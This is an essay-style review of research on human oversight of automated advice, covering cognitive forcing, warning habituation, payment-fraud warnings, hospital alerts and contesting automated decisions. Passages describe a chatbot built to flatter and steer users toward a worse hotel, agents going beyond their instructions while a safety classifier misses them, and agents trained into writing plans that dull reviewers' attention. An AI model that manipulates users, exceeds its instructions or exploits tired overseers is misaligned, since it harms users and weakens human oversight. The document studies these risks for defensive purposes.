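A person who skips a check may have decided that it isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the work of checking against what they stand to gain. Forcing makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, and the alternative is to make checking take less effort.

In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. In easy mazes, they followed wrong advice just as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, explanations reduced overreliance. Simpler explanations reduced it further, and so did larger payments for correct answers. In the last study, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations when they were easy to understand or when the mazes were harder.

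This may be why explanations failed in earlier experiments. People have little reason to read an explanation if reading it takes as long as doing the task. It also suggests that the system could show the customer's sentence about the charger next to the refund report's list of missing items, instead of making the representative wait. Comparing the two takes a second or two and should turn few right answers into wrong ones, because the representative doesn't have to reason from scratch.

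Mazes suit this approach unusually well because everything needed to check a route is on the screen. An explanation of why a television failed would be much harder to check if the diagnostic report were in another department's files. People can also readily believe an explanation that is easy to follow, so the display has to include evidence that could show the advice is wrong.

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 to correct spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one that they had to complete mentally. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions.

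In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), partial explanations did better than no explanation but worse than complete ones. If explanations helped mainly by leaving a gap for people to fill, the partial ones should have done best. The result fits better with the idea that explanations help by making advice easier to check, since a fuller explanation gives people more to check against. A designer who can show staff all the evidence in a readable form probably shouldn't hide some of it to make them think.

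### Forcing in written work

A meal question has one right answer, but an AI-drafted letter can be mostly right and still contain an error in one sentence. The letter also takes longer to read, so people are more tempted to accept it.

One of Chen and Gero's six chatbot designs made users decide first. After sending a request, they had to draft a tentative answer, which the chatbot then commented on and added ideas to. This design caused the smallest rise in frustration of the six, and several participants liked being asked for their view. But it was also the only one that did not significantly improve how well users later remembered their own text. Chen and Gero suggest this may be because users contributed an idea at the start but still received prose they could adopt with little further thought. A decide-first design may therefore need a second step that makes people compare their answer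 with the machine's.

Two designs gave users only part of what they wanted. One limited each reply to a single sentence, and the other replied only with questions. Participants who used either design later picked out their own sentence from four alternatives almost every time, compared with 63% of the time for the ordinary chatbot. Those who received single sentences often built a text piece by piece, asking for a claim, then evidence, then an example. They sent about six messages per task, compared with two for the ordinary chatbot.

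Participants also felt that the text was more their own with every modified chatbot. On a five-point scale, ownership rose from 2.0 with the ordinary chatbot to about 4.3 with the questioning one. But remembering a text and feeling responsible for it are at best indirect signs of having checked it. Writing also took longer, from a little over 3 minutes per text with the ordinary chatbot to about twice that with the questioning one or the one that required long prompts.

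A study of investment decisions suggests that starting from people's own reasoning can also mean they get fewer new ideas. *AI help me think but for myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI that built on users' reasoning with one that simply made recommendations. The first fitted better with how people thought and led to slightly better outcomes, but the recommending AI offered more new insights and took less effort to use. An employee who has to start from their own view may find it harder to see what they have missed.

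People can also be made to think after they have seen the advice but before they accept it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people, who reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for jobs such as analysing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers planted an error in three of the five plans: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the error.

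People who answered the question about assumptions overlooked fewer planted errors than people who answered the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. This is weaker evidence than the abstract's claim that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. Doing both exercises also didn't work better than the "Proceed" button, although participants rated the combination as more helpful than either exercise alone.

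A second analysis makes the result harder to interpret. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback, even though its raw average was higher. The adjusted model also reverses the raw order of the tasks, with higher accuracy where the plan contained an error. One possible explanation is that the model's outcome was coded backwards, in which case the adjusted result would also favour the assumptions question. Until this is resolved, the experiment is weak support for any particular forcing question.

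Twelve interviews by the same team show more clearly how such a question could help. Seven of the 12 participants opened the source document only after the AI had produced its plan and draft. When participants had to answer a question about the plan, they often went back to the source, which for a claims handler would be the claim file. Some of them had hardly looked at the source before.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forced replies against a chatbot that tried to steer its users. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation. At fixed points the chatbot flattered them, introduced topics they had not raised or pushed a particular choice. In one case it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. A separate program monitored the conversation, and an animated dog barked when the program detected manipulation.

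Without a warning, people went along with 71.7% of the chatbot's attempts to steer them. With a warning that they could dismiss, this fell to 53.7%. When they had to write a reply to the warning before continuing, it was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. With 30 people in each group, the experiment doesn't show that requiring a reply made the warning less effective, but it also gives no evidence that the extra effort works better than a plain warning, which already tells people where to look. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that composing a reply may compete for the attention people need to examine the message, but they didn't measure attention.

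Unlike the forcing designs in the meal experiment, the plain warning had the advantage of appearing only when the monitoring program flagged a possible problem. Its success therefore depended on the program, which matched the planned pattern of manipulation about 80% of the time in use, down from 92% when the researchers selected it.

### When the advice is biased

In a study published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, Vejandla, Ray and colleagues tested three forcing designs on psychiatric risk decisions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that the experiment had 373 participants and that none of the designs reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about the risk of violence. The designs failed most clearly among people who don't enjoy mental effort.

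In the meal experiment, an overlooked ingredient was visible in the photograph. Biased advice can be harder to spot, because a recommendation that overstates the danger posed by one group of patients may look reasonable in any single case. Thinking for longer about one patient won't necessarily reveal a pattern that shows up only across many.

Changing the form of the advice has worked better. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system only flagged a feature of the case, without recommending a response, their decisions stayed unbiased.

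A flag is similar to the partial-answer form of forcing because the person still has to work out what to do, but it adds no delay or extra screen. A benefits office, for example, could show staff a note that a claimant's address has changed twice instead of a recommendation to suspend payment. The flag could still be biased if the system raised it more often for some groups, so this approach limits the damage but doesn't fix the system.

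### Who benefits

Need for cognition is a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys and seeks out demanding mental work. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats it as a particularly relevant difference between users, because earlier research found that people with more of it gain more from cognitive forcing. De Jong and colleagues found that results varied with both the trait and task difficulty.

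Buçinca and colleagues split their participants at the median score for need for cognition. On the full task, when the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy from 2% to 11% in the high-scoring group. The rise from 3% to 6% in the low-scoring group was not significant. The researchers warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups.

The evidence for that warning is weak. Both groups got significantly better at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Where only one group's gain was significant, that doesn't establish that the two gains differed. The low-scoring group also made many more mistakes that didn't come from following the AI, so part of the gap may reflect how well people could do the task on their own. If so, training might help them more than a stricter form of forcing.

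An employer could give people better evidence for the types of case they struggle with, and make them think before they see or accept the machine's advice only when they know enough to find the right answer. It could hardly use personality tests to decide which screens staff see.

### Why people dislike the designs that work

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Forcing made the system seem more complex, with an average rating of 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64 for ordinary explanations. Trust and willingness to use the system were slightly but not significantly lower, and people found the task no more difficult.

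The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. Participants who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. This could mean that the effective designs put people off, or that people who trust an AI follow its mistakes regardless of the design. People who enjoy thinking seemed to gain the most from forcing, but they also trusted and liked the system less with it, while the others' ratings hardly changed.

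People may object to extra steps partly because they notice the effort but not the benefit. A participant who waits 30 seconds has no way of knowing that the wait prevented a mistake. People also object when the exchange seems unfair. One of Chen and Gero's participants complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words" from the chatbot that required long prompts. Many wanted to switch between questions and direct help as their work progressed.

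This makes staff satisfaction a poor guide to whether forcing works in a service organisation. A manager who picks the screen with the best ratings may pick the one that lets the most errors through. Ignoring the ratings is risky too, because employees who resent a step will look for ways around it. One of Chen and Gero's participants met the minimum prompt length by pasting in the chatbot's earlier replies.

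### The missing tests in service work

The participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public doing short tasks online. Clinicians took part in the study of mental health emergencies, and *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial with medical professionals, but both groups judged written cases, and the randomised trial involved no AI. None of the experiments studied bank, insurance or benefits staff working on their own cases.

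Service employees differ from these participants in ways that could make the results better or worse. They know their work, so they may reject good advice less often when they have to think for themselves. But they also have queues and handling-time targets. If a manager requires staff to enter their own answer before seeing the advice but doesn't relax the time target, staff have a reason to enter whatever is quickest.

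An employer could test this itself. It could randomly assign comparable cases to the usual screen or a forcing screen, and have experienced staff recheck a sample from each, including cases where the employee accepted the advice. The recheck would show both the machine errors that forcing helped employees catch and the correct advice it led them to reject, which are needed for the break-even calculation. The test would have to run for months because a claims handler might face the forced step thousands of times a year, whereas Buçinca and colleagues' participants finished in about 15 minutes.

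## Confirmations, warnings and delays that people meet again and again

Habituation is the decline in people's attention to a warning or prompt as they see it repeatedly. A claims handler who reads a confirmation box carefully on Monday morning may be clicking through it without reading by the afternoon. Most experiments on cognitive forcing lasted only minutes, so they could hardly detect habituation.

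### How attention wears off

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) traces habituation to the way people recognise things. Someone who sees a warning for the first time forms a mental model of it. When a similar warning appears, they unconsciously compare it with the model. If the two match, they look less closely and respond to the warning they remember, even if the words on the screen are different. A change in appearance breaks the match and brings attention back. A day without warnings also helps, because the memory fades.

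Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning.

Vance and colleagues followed the process over a working week. Fifteen people looked at computer warnings and other software images in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day. Their eyes rested on fewer points each time, from an average of 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. It fell more slowly for warnings that changed their appearance, for example by turning red or jiggling.

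A second experiment measured behaviour over three weeks, as 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own Android phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told participants to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos, and had quizzed them on the list. The warning always looked the same for one group and kept changing in appearance for the other.

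Both groups at first refused 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, refusals had fallen to 55% with the unchanging warning and 76% with the varied one. Participants saw only about five warnings per weekday, so attention can wear off even when people don't see warnings very often.

The researchers' statistical model shows how small losses add up. With the unchanging warning, the log-odds that a typical participant refuses a dangerous app after seeing *n* warnings are

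2.082 − 0.027*n*.

Each warning cut the odds of refusal by about 2.7%. The change from one warning to the next was small, but the chance of refusal fell from 89% at the start to about 68% after 50 warnings and 54% after 71, roughly the number each person saw. With varied warnings, the odds fell by about 1.2% each time.

Inattention may not be the only reason refusals fell. People who installed a forbidden app and saw nothing bad happen could reasonably have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. But both groups could learn that lesson, and refusals fell by 32 points when the warning stayed the same and by 11 when it varied. Varying the warning therefore prevented about two thirds of the decline, which suggests that most of it came from lost attention. A new design would do little about the part that came from experience, since people who have learned that a warning is usually pointless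 will ignore it however it looks.

### Permission prompts for an AI agent

The largest recent test of repeated prompts comes from Claude Code, a programming tool in which an AI agent edits files and runs commands for a developer. It used to ask the developer to approve many of these actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) explains why the company replaced most of those prompts with a classifier that automatically blocks actions it flags as dangerous.

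Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped the dangerous command, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers who met the dangerous prompt early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The automated check performed equally well throughout.

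The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but tiredness would produce the same pattern, as would a difference between people if those who click fastest reach the fiftieth prompt most often. The fall explains only a small part of the failure, because 83% of testers approved the command even when they were fresh. Participants in Vance and colleagues' study started with an 87% refusal rate. They had a short list of things to refuse, written in plain language, and a warning that they could lose course credit for approving too many dangerous apps. The two tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but knowing what to look for and having a reason to care probably matter more than how many prompts a person has already seen.

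In ordinary use, developers approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. Anthropic contrasts it with how users respond when the agent presents a whole plan for approval, which they reject 39% of the time. People evidently engage more with plans, but the gap between rejection rates of 3% and 39% overstates the difference in vigilance. A plan also gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject it because they would rather do the job another way.

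Developers' efforts to avoid the prompts are clearer evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, and because users chose their own mode, people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

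These results may not hold outside software. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, whereas a benefits officer may know the claimant's file and have to answer for a mistake. But the officer may also have a handling-time target, which the testers apparently did not. Anthropic was also justifying a product change that lets its agents run longer without interruption, and it reports that teams using the new mode complete about 25% more code changes. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough to remain substantial even if some of the details are wrong, but the human figure may be unusually low.

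### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage lasts beyond a single session, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who supervises an agent does less of the underlying work, so their skill and their grasp of the situation decline, making them less able to step in when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

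Mitchell and colleagues also describe a version of the feedback loop that runs through training. An alert reviewer questions a weak plan, but a tired one approves it if it reads well. If developers treat every approval as a sign of success, they will train the agent to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make reviewers less careful. Mitchell and colleagues call this loop potential and don't report a system in which it has happened. Their paper is an argument based on earlier research and on developers' accounts of their own work. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits their argument only in part, since a few hours of clicking can dull attention but can hardly destroy a skill.

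Vance and colleagues' field experiment shows that one way people adapt to prompts is by ignoring them. This is one reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks permission to act, often in the middle of a long sequence that the person has to keep in mind.

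Mitchell and colleagues first propose what they call strategic friction. At a high-stakes moment, the system might ask the user what assumption an approval rests on, or require the user to verify something before the agent takes a step with serious consequences. They combine this with measures that reduce the number of decisions. Developers would define what an agent may do without asking, automate checks that need no judgement, and group related actions so that a person reviews a finished piece of work. Employers would add breaks and rotation, remove output targets that discourage scrutiny, and prevent anyone who benefits from an approval from reviewing it.

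Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors, or "canaries", to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large canary test. A service organisation could use the same method to find out why its override rate has fallen. If staff change fewer outputs but still catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the system has probably improved, but if they catch only 3, they have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could turn the scores into performance targets. Staff might then learn to spot the planted errors but miss most others.

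### Warnings and holds on bank payments

Banks use friction against authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades a customer to make the transfer themselves. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, tested several designs in a simulated banking app. Their analysis covers 8,958 UK adults who each dealt with three payment requests: a kitchen fitter's invoice, a second-hand laptop and an overdue tax bill. One request was fraudulent and contained clues that it was. Participants had an incentive to make the genuine payments and avoid the fraudulent one.

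The control app showed warnings like those banks already used. Other versions added messages about the money a customer could lose, added prominent buttons to cancel the payment or save it for later, or showed warnings mainly for payments that looked risky.

| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Made the genuine payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Ordinary warnings plus buttons | 10% | about 43% |
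| Warnings mainly on risky payments | no clear change | 65% |
| Warnings mainly on risky payments, plus buttons | 4% | 50% |

The added messages cut fraudulent payments by about a fifth overall, but had no significant effect when the fraud came third. The buttons still worked at that point. The version that combined them with targeted warnings cut fraudulent payments from 27% to 5% when the fraud came first and from 18% to 1% when it came third. However, participants made only three payments in one sitting, which is much less exposure than a year of using a banking app.

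The buttons may have worked because they made stopping as easy as continuing. A warning alerts customers to a possible problem but leaves "pay" as the obvious next step. Participants took no longer with the new buttons, so the benefit didn't come from delay. The equivalent for an employee handling a machine's suggestion would be a prominent "send back for checking" button beside "approve".

People also completed fewer genuine payments. Akesson and colleagues think the experiment exaggerates this drop, because they had told participants that some requests might be fraudulent. Even a smaller drop would matter, because fraud is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and a bank switches from ordinary warnings to the best design, with the effects in the table. The switch would stop about 2 more frauds, but it would lead customers to cancel or postpone about 700 genuine payments. If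 the bank could limit the switch to 100 payments that included all 10 frauds, it would still stop about 2 more frauds but disrupt only about 6 genuine payments.

*Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), which Axiom Economics wrote for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, likewise favours fewer warnings, aimed at high-risk payments. It argues that frequent warnings lead to "muscle memory", and that slowing legitimate payments has costs for the economy. But it acknowledges relatively little research on whether such measures work outside simulations. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* (Gulesci, 2024) registers a Central Bank of Ireland trial with a planned 3,000 participants, which also uses a simulated app.

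Evidence from live banking is weaker. BioCatch, a fraud-prevention vendor, reports that National Australia Bank customers abandoned payments worth more than A$195 million in the six months to March 2025, after the bank introduced alerts based on customers' behaviour. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those payments were scams or how many customers would have abandoned them anyway. The evidence on payment holds is mostly opinion. In a vendor-commissioned survey reported by The Paypers, 75% of UK adults thought that delays of up to 72 hours were ineffective against fraud, but respondents can't observe the scams that a delay prevented. Only a third of respondents said they read fraud warnings before paying.

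A bank can benefit from showing a warning even if customers don't read it. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Clear scam warnings meant bank not liable for fraud loss* (2026) describes a New Zealand couple who sought a refund after $16,700 left their joint accounts. The bank had sent text messages warning of a scam, and did not have to bear the loss. Where warnings shift losses onto customers, banks have an incentive to show more of them, but this makes people more likely to stop reading them.

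The UK has shifted the incentive the other way by requiring payment firms to reimburse most victims since October 2024. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* reports the regulator's finding that this type of fraud has fallen and that banks have done more to prevent it, with no sign that customers have become less cautious. The fall can't be credited to any particular warning or hold, but a bank that pays for the frauds it misses has a reason to find out which of its warnings work.

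### Hospital alerts and written justifications

Hospitals have decades of experience with prompts that people dismiss. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so some overrides were sound.

One response is to use a "hard stop" instead of relying on clinicians' attention. A hard stop blocks an order unless the clinician takes an extra step, usually a phone call to the pharmacy. In a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals that began in 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a nearly hard stop on prescribing the anticoagulant warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the block or to standard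 practice. Penn Medicine reported that clinicians dropped the order in 57.2% of cases with the block and 13.5% without it.

After six months, the university's ethics board ended the trial early. Four patients who needed one of the two drugs had received it late because of the block, although none came to harm. The block fired 194 times, so compared with standard practice it prevented about 85 orders, or about 21 for each delayed treatment. Whether the block was worth these delays depends on how many of the 85 orders would have led to bleeding, which the trial did not measure.

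People can't click through a block out of habit, but a block also stops them in the exceptional cases where they should go ahead. The Philadelphia clinicians had a way around theirs, and four patients still waited too long. The way around a block has to be quick enough for the person waiting, as it does when a bank holds a house payment.

Asking for an acknowledgement is milder and seems to achieve less. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an alert about prescribing warfarin with common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians had to respond to it before continuing, but it worked no better than a passive commercial alert.

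Requiring a written reason that other people will see is more promising. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, ran an 18-month trial in 47 practices with 248 clinicians. In some practices, a clinician who prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that did not call for one was prompted to type a justification, which went into the patient's record. If they typed nothing, a note that they had given no justification went into the record instead. The prompt disappeared if the clinician cancelled the antibiotic.

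Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in practices with the justification prompt. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices, so the prompt accounts for about 7 of the 18 points. The rest may reflect the training all the clinicians received, their knowledge that researchers were watching, or a general trend. Such influences can have a large effect. In a smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, prescribing for infections that don't need antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2% overall, but the researchers could not link the fall to the justification prompt or to either of the other measures they tested.

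Unlike the box that makes staff explain why they rejected a machine's suggestion, the justification prompt adds effort only to the risky action. It also creates the accountability that Le and Kunz found missing among complacent service workers. That may be why it still had an effect after 18 months, since clinicians who stop noticing how the prompt looks still know that a colleague may read what they write in it.

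ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) describes a follow-up in which inappropriate prescribing rose again after the measures, including the prompt, ended. An organisation that uses such a prompt should expect to keep it in place.

Feedback that did not interrupt consultations also reduced inappropriate prescribing. At other practices in Meeker and colleagues' trial, clinicians received a monthly email comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers, and inappropriate prescribing fell by about 5 percentage points more than in the control practices. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials, found more consistent results for accountability and feedback than for digital tools alone.

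### Where to put the friction

An organisation should make interruptions rarer than most would think necessary, since five warnings a day were enough to wear people down within three weeks. It also has to count all the prompts each employee sees. The fraud team, the privacy team and the software supplier may each add one confirmation that seldom appears, but together they can produce dozens a day. The organisation could require a team that wants a new prompt to remove an old one.

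If the remaining prompts appear only before actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse, such as refusing a claim, staff see fewer of them and have a better reason to read them. The hospital trial suggests blocking an action outright only when a wrong action would do more harm than a delay.

Reviewing a whole plan or decision is probably better than approving its parts one by one. An employee who confirms a claimant's address, income and household size on separate screens may never consider whether refusing the claim makes sense. The 39% rejection rate makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is, and people overlook mistakes in plans too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show accurately what it would do. Someone who approves a plan should therefore also see a list of what the system did differently.

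Varying a warning has good experimental support, but it only slows habituation. Vance and colleagues needed 16 versions of their warning, which they rotated every four days, and refusals still fell by 11 points. Changing the content could help more. A bank's warning could name the payee and what looks suspicious about the payment, so that it differs each time and gives the customer useful information. Moving a button around the screen would also add variety, but it would mainly annoy people and could shut out customers who navigate by keyboard or screen reader.

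### Whether an automated check should replace the prompt

If people stop one dangerous command in seven and a machine stops nine in ten, an organisation might do better to stop asking people to confirm commands. Anthropic's figures can be used to calculate how much the testers would have added to the automated check.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
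| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, instead of 937 with the check alone. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it let through, perhaps because both tended to miss the less obvious dangers. These results are a strong argument for replacing the prompt for routine approvals of single actions.

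An automated check is weaker when an action's danger depends on what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A developer who asks an agent to "clean up" a code change, for example, has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows best whether they agreed, so asking them still makes sense if the system does so rarely enough.

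The same post gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, so people could be prompted only rarely. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The check would flag about 8 of them, along with 40 harmless ones. A person would see 48 prompts instead of 10,000, and about one in six should be refused. But if people approved these prompts as readily as the testers did, they would let through 7 of the 8 dangerous actions flagged, and the combination would stop far fewer dangerous actions than the check alone. Rarer prompts might make people more careful, but Anthropic's study didn't test this.

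A person who receives a flagged case therefore needs to see why the system flagged it, and people should not be able to approve some actions on the spot. Claude Code's new mode partly follows this approach. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. The tool returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users can't approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, within the mode, so they must leave it or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

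Service work is harder to check automatically. A command that deletes a database is visibly dangerous, but a letter that wrongly blames a customer's electricity supply looks like a correct one. An automated check with access to the diagnostic report could catch the error by comparing the two documents, but it could not catch a mistake that only the customer knows about.

Replacing the prompt with a check also hides the check's failures. In the example of 10,000 actions, about two dangerous ones would go through without anyone being asked to confirm them. An organisation would have to plant errors in the check's input and have experienced staff re-examine a random sample of the cases it passed to find out how often that happens.

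## What it means to be able to contest an automated decision

Contestability gives customers a way to get mistakes corrected, including those that only they can see.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a first-time buyer, Aisha, whose bank automatically refuses her a mortgage because her debts look too high for her income. The recorded figure could be wrong because of a clerical error, a faulty formula or old data. To use invented numbers, suppose the bank refuses anyone whose monthly debt payments would exceed 40% of income. Aisha earns €4,000 a month, and her payments, including the new mortgage, would be €1,200, or 30%. But the bank's file still lists a €600-a-month car loan that she has paid off, which raises the figure to 45%.

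### A narrow and a broad definition

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision-maker revoke, review, correct or rerun a decision. Their definition covers one person and one past decision, and for simplicity they assume that no human took part in making that decision.

On a broader account, a system is contestable if people can intervene in it throughout its life, including during its design, as part of a continuing relationship between those who run it and those it affects. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) discusses one version, Marco Almada's "contestability by design", in which a representative sample of affected people would help design the system so that they can find problems before it decides any cases.

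Each definition leaves something out. A bank could satisfy much of the broad definition by holding design workshops and still give Aisha no way to correct her file. The narrow one concerns information, but Aisha could have all the information she needs and still have nobody to send it to. It also treats her case in isolation, although the bank may have left repaid loans on thousands of files. Someone with a refusal letter needs a practical way to challenge the decision and get it corrected, which requires more than information but less than a system that stays open to challenge throughout its life.

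### Five responses to one refusal

An explanation would give Aisha the reason for the refusal, but it wouldn't change the result.

Recourse is advice on how Aisha could change her circumstances so that a future application succeeds. On the bank's figures, she would qualify if she earned €500 more a month or cut her payments by €200. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that recourse assumes the decision was right, whereas contestability starts from the possibility that it was wrong. The advice would describe the bank's system accurately, but Aisha would be trying to earn more to offset a debt she doesn't have.

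If she opts out, a loan officer decides instead of the system. This helps if the officer asks for recent statements, but an officer who applies the same limit to the same file will also refuse her.

A complaint expresses dissatisfaction, perhaps about a six-week wait. A bank can respond by apologising and sending an applicant €50 without reopening the application. Organisations may take complaints and challenges to decisions through the same form, which makes it easy to answer a challenge with an apology.

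To contest the refusal, Aisha sends proof that she repaid the car loan and demands a new decision based on the correct figures. She needs an explanation to know that she should dispute the loan, but some true explanations wouldn't help her. If the bank tells her that she would have qualified with €500 more income, she learns nothing about the car loan. But if it tells her that she would have qualified with a ratio of 40%, she can work out that hers is 30% and see that something is wrong.

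### What a working challenge needs

Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics framework. The submissions described a sequence in which a person learns of the decision and of the right to challenge it, receives an explanation, has the decision reviewed and gets a new outcome. Many submitters also wanted enforceable rights and redress.

| Element | What Aisha needs | What happens without it |
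|---|---|---|
| Notice | A message that the bank has refused her and that she can challenge the refusal | She assumes that the decision is final |
| Reasons | The recorded ratio and the 40% limit | She guesses that her deposit was too small and argues about that |
| Access to the evidence | The list of debts in the bank's file | She knows that 45% is wrong but can't find the mistake |
| A forum with standards | An office that has to judge her challenge by known rules | Her letter sits in a general inbox, or fails for reasons nobody could predict |
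| A reviewer with power | Someone who can correct the file and reverse the refusal | A sympathetic agent agrees with her but can't change anything |
| A deadline | An answer while the house is still for sale | The bank corrects its mistake after someone else has bought the house |
| A remedy | A new decision, and compensation if the error cost her money | The bank admits the error and invites her to apply again at today's higher interest rate |

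Real procedures often lack several of these at once. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users about content moderation, in which 230 had appealed a platform's decision. Many had received no instructions on how to start, and some never got an answer.

The forum's standards should separate the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to reverse a decision, as Huang and Grote do. A letter from the car lender confirming that Aisha has closed her account should be enough to start a review. The recalculated ratio should then be enough to reverse the refusal. If the bank demands the recalculation before it starts a review, she has to prove the error from records that only the bank holds.

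### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation techniques can't justify reversing a decision by themselves. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved a rejected applicant's chances. This result looks absurd and suggests that the model makes mistakes about people like this applicant. But most models make mistakes somewhere, and this refusal could still be right.

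They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker by its own standards. The simplest is evidence that the data is wrong, as with Aisha's car loan. Another is relevant information the system never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

The third is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices could have produced another model that performs just as well overall. Suppose 70 out of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve. Whichever decision the data justify, at least 30 of the models are wrong about this person, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

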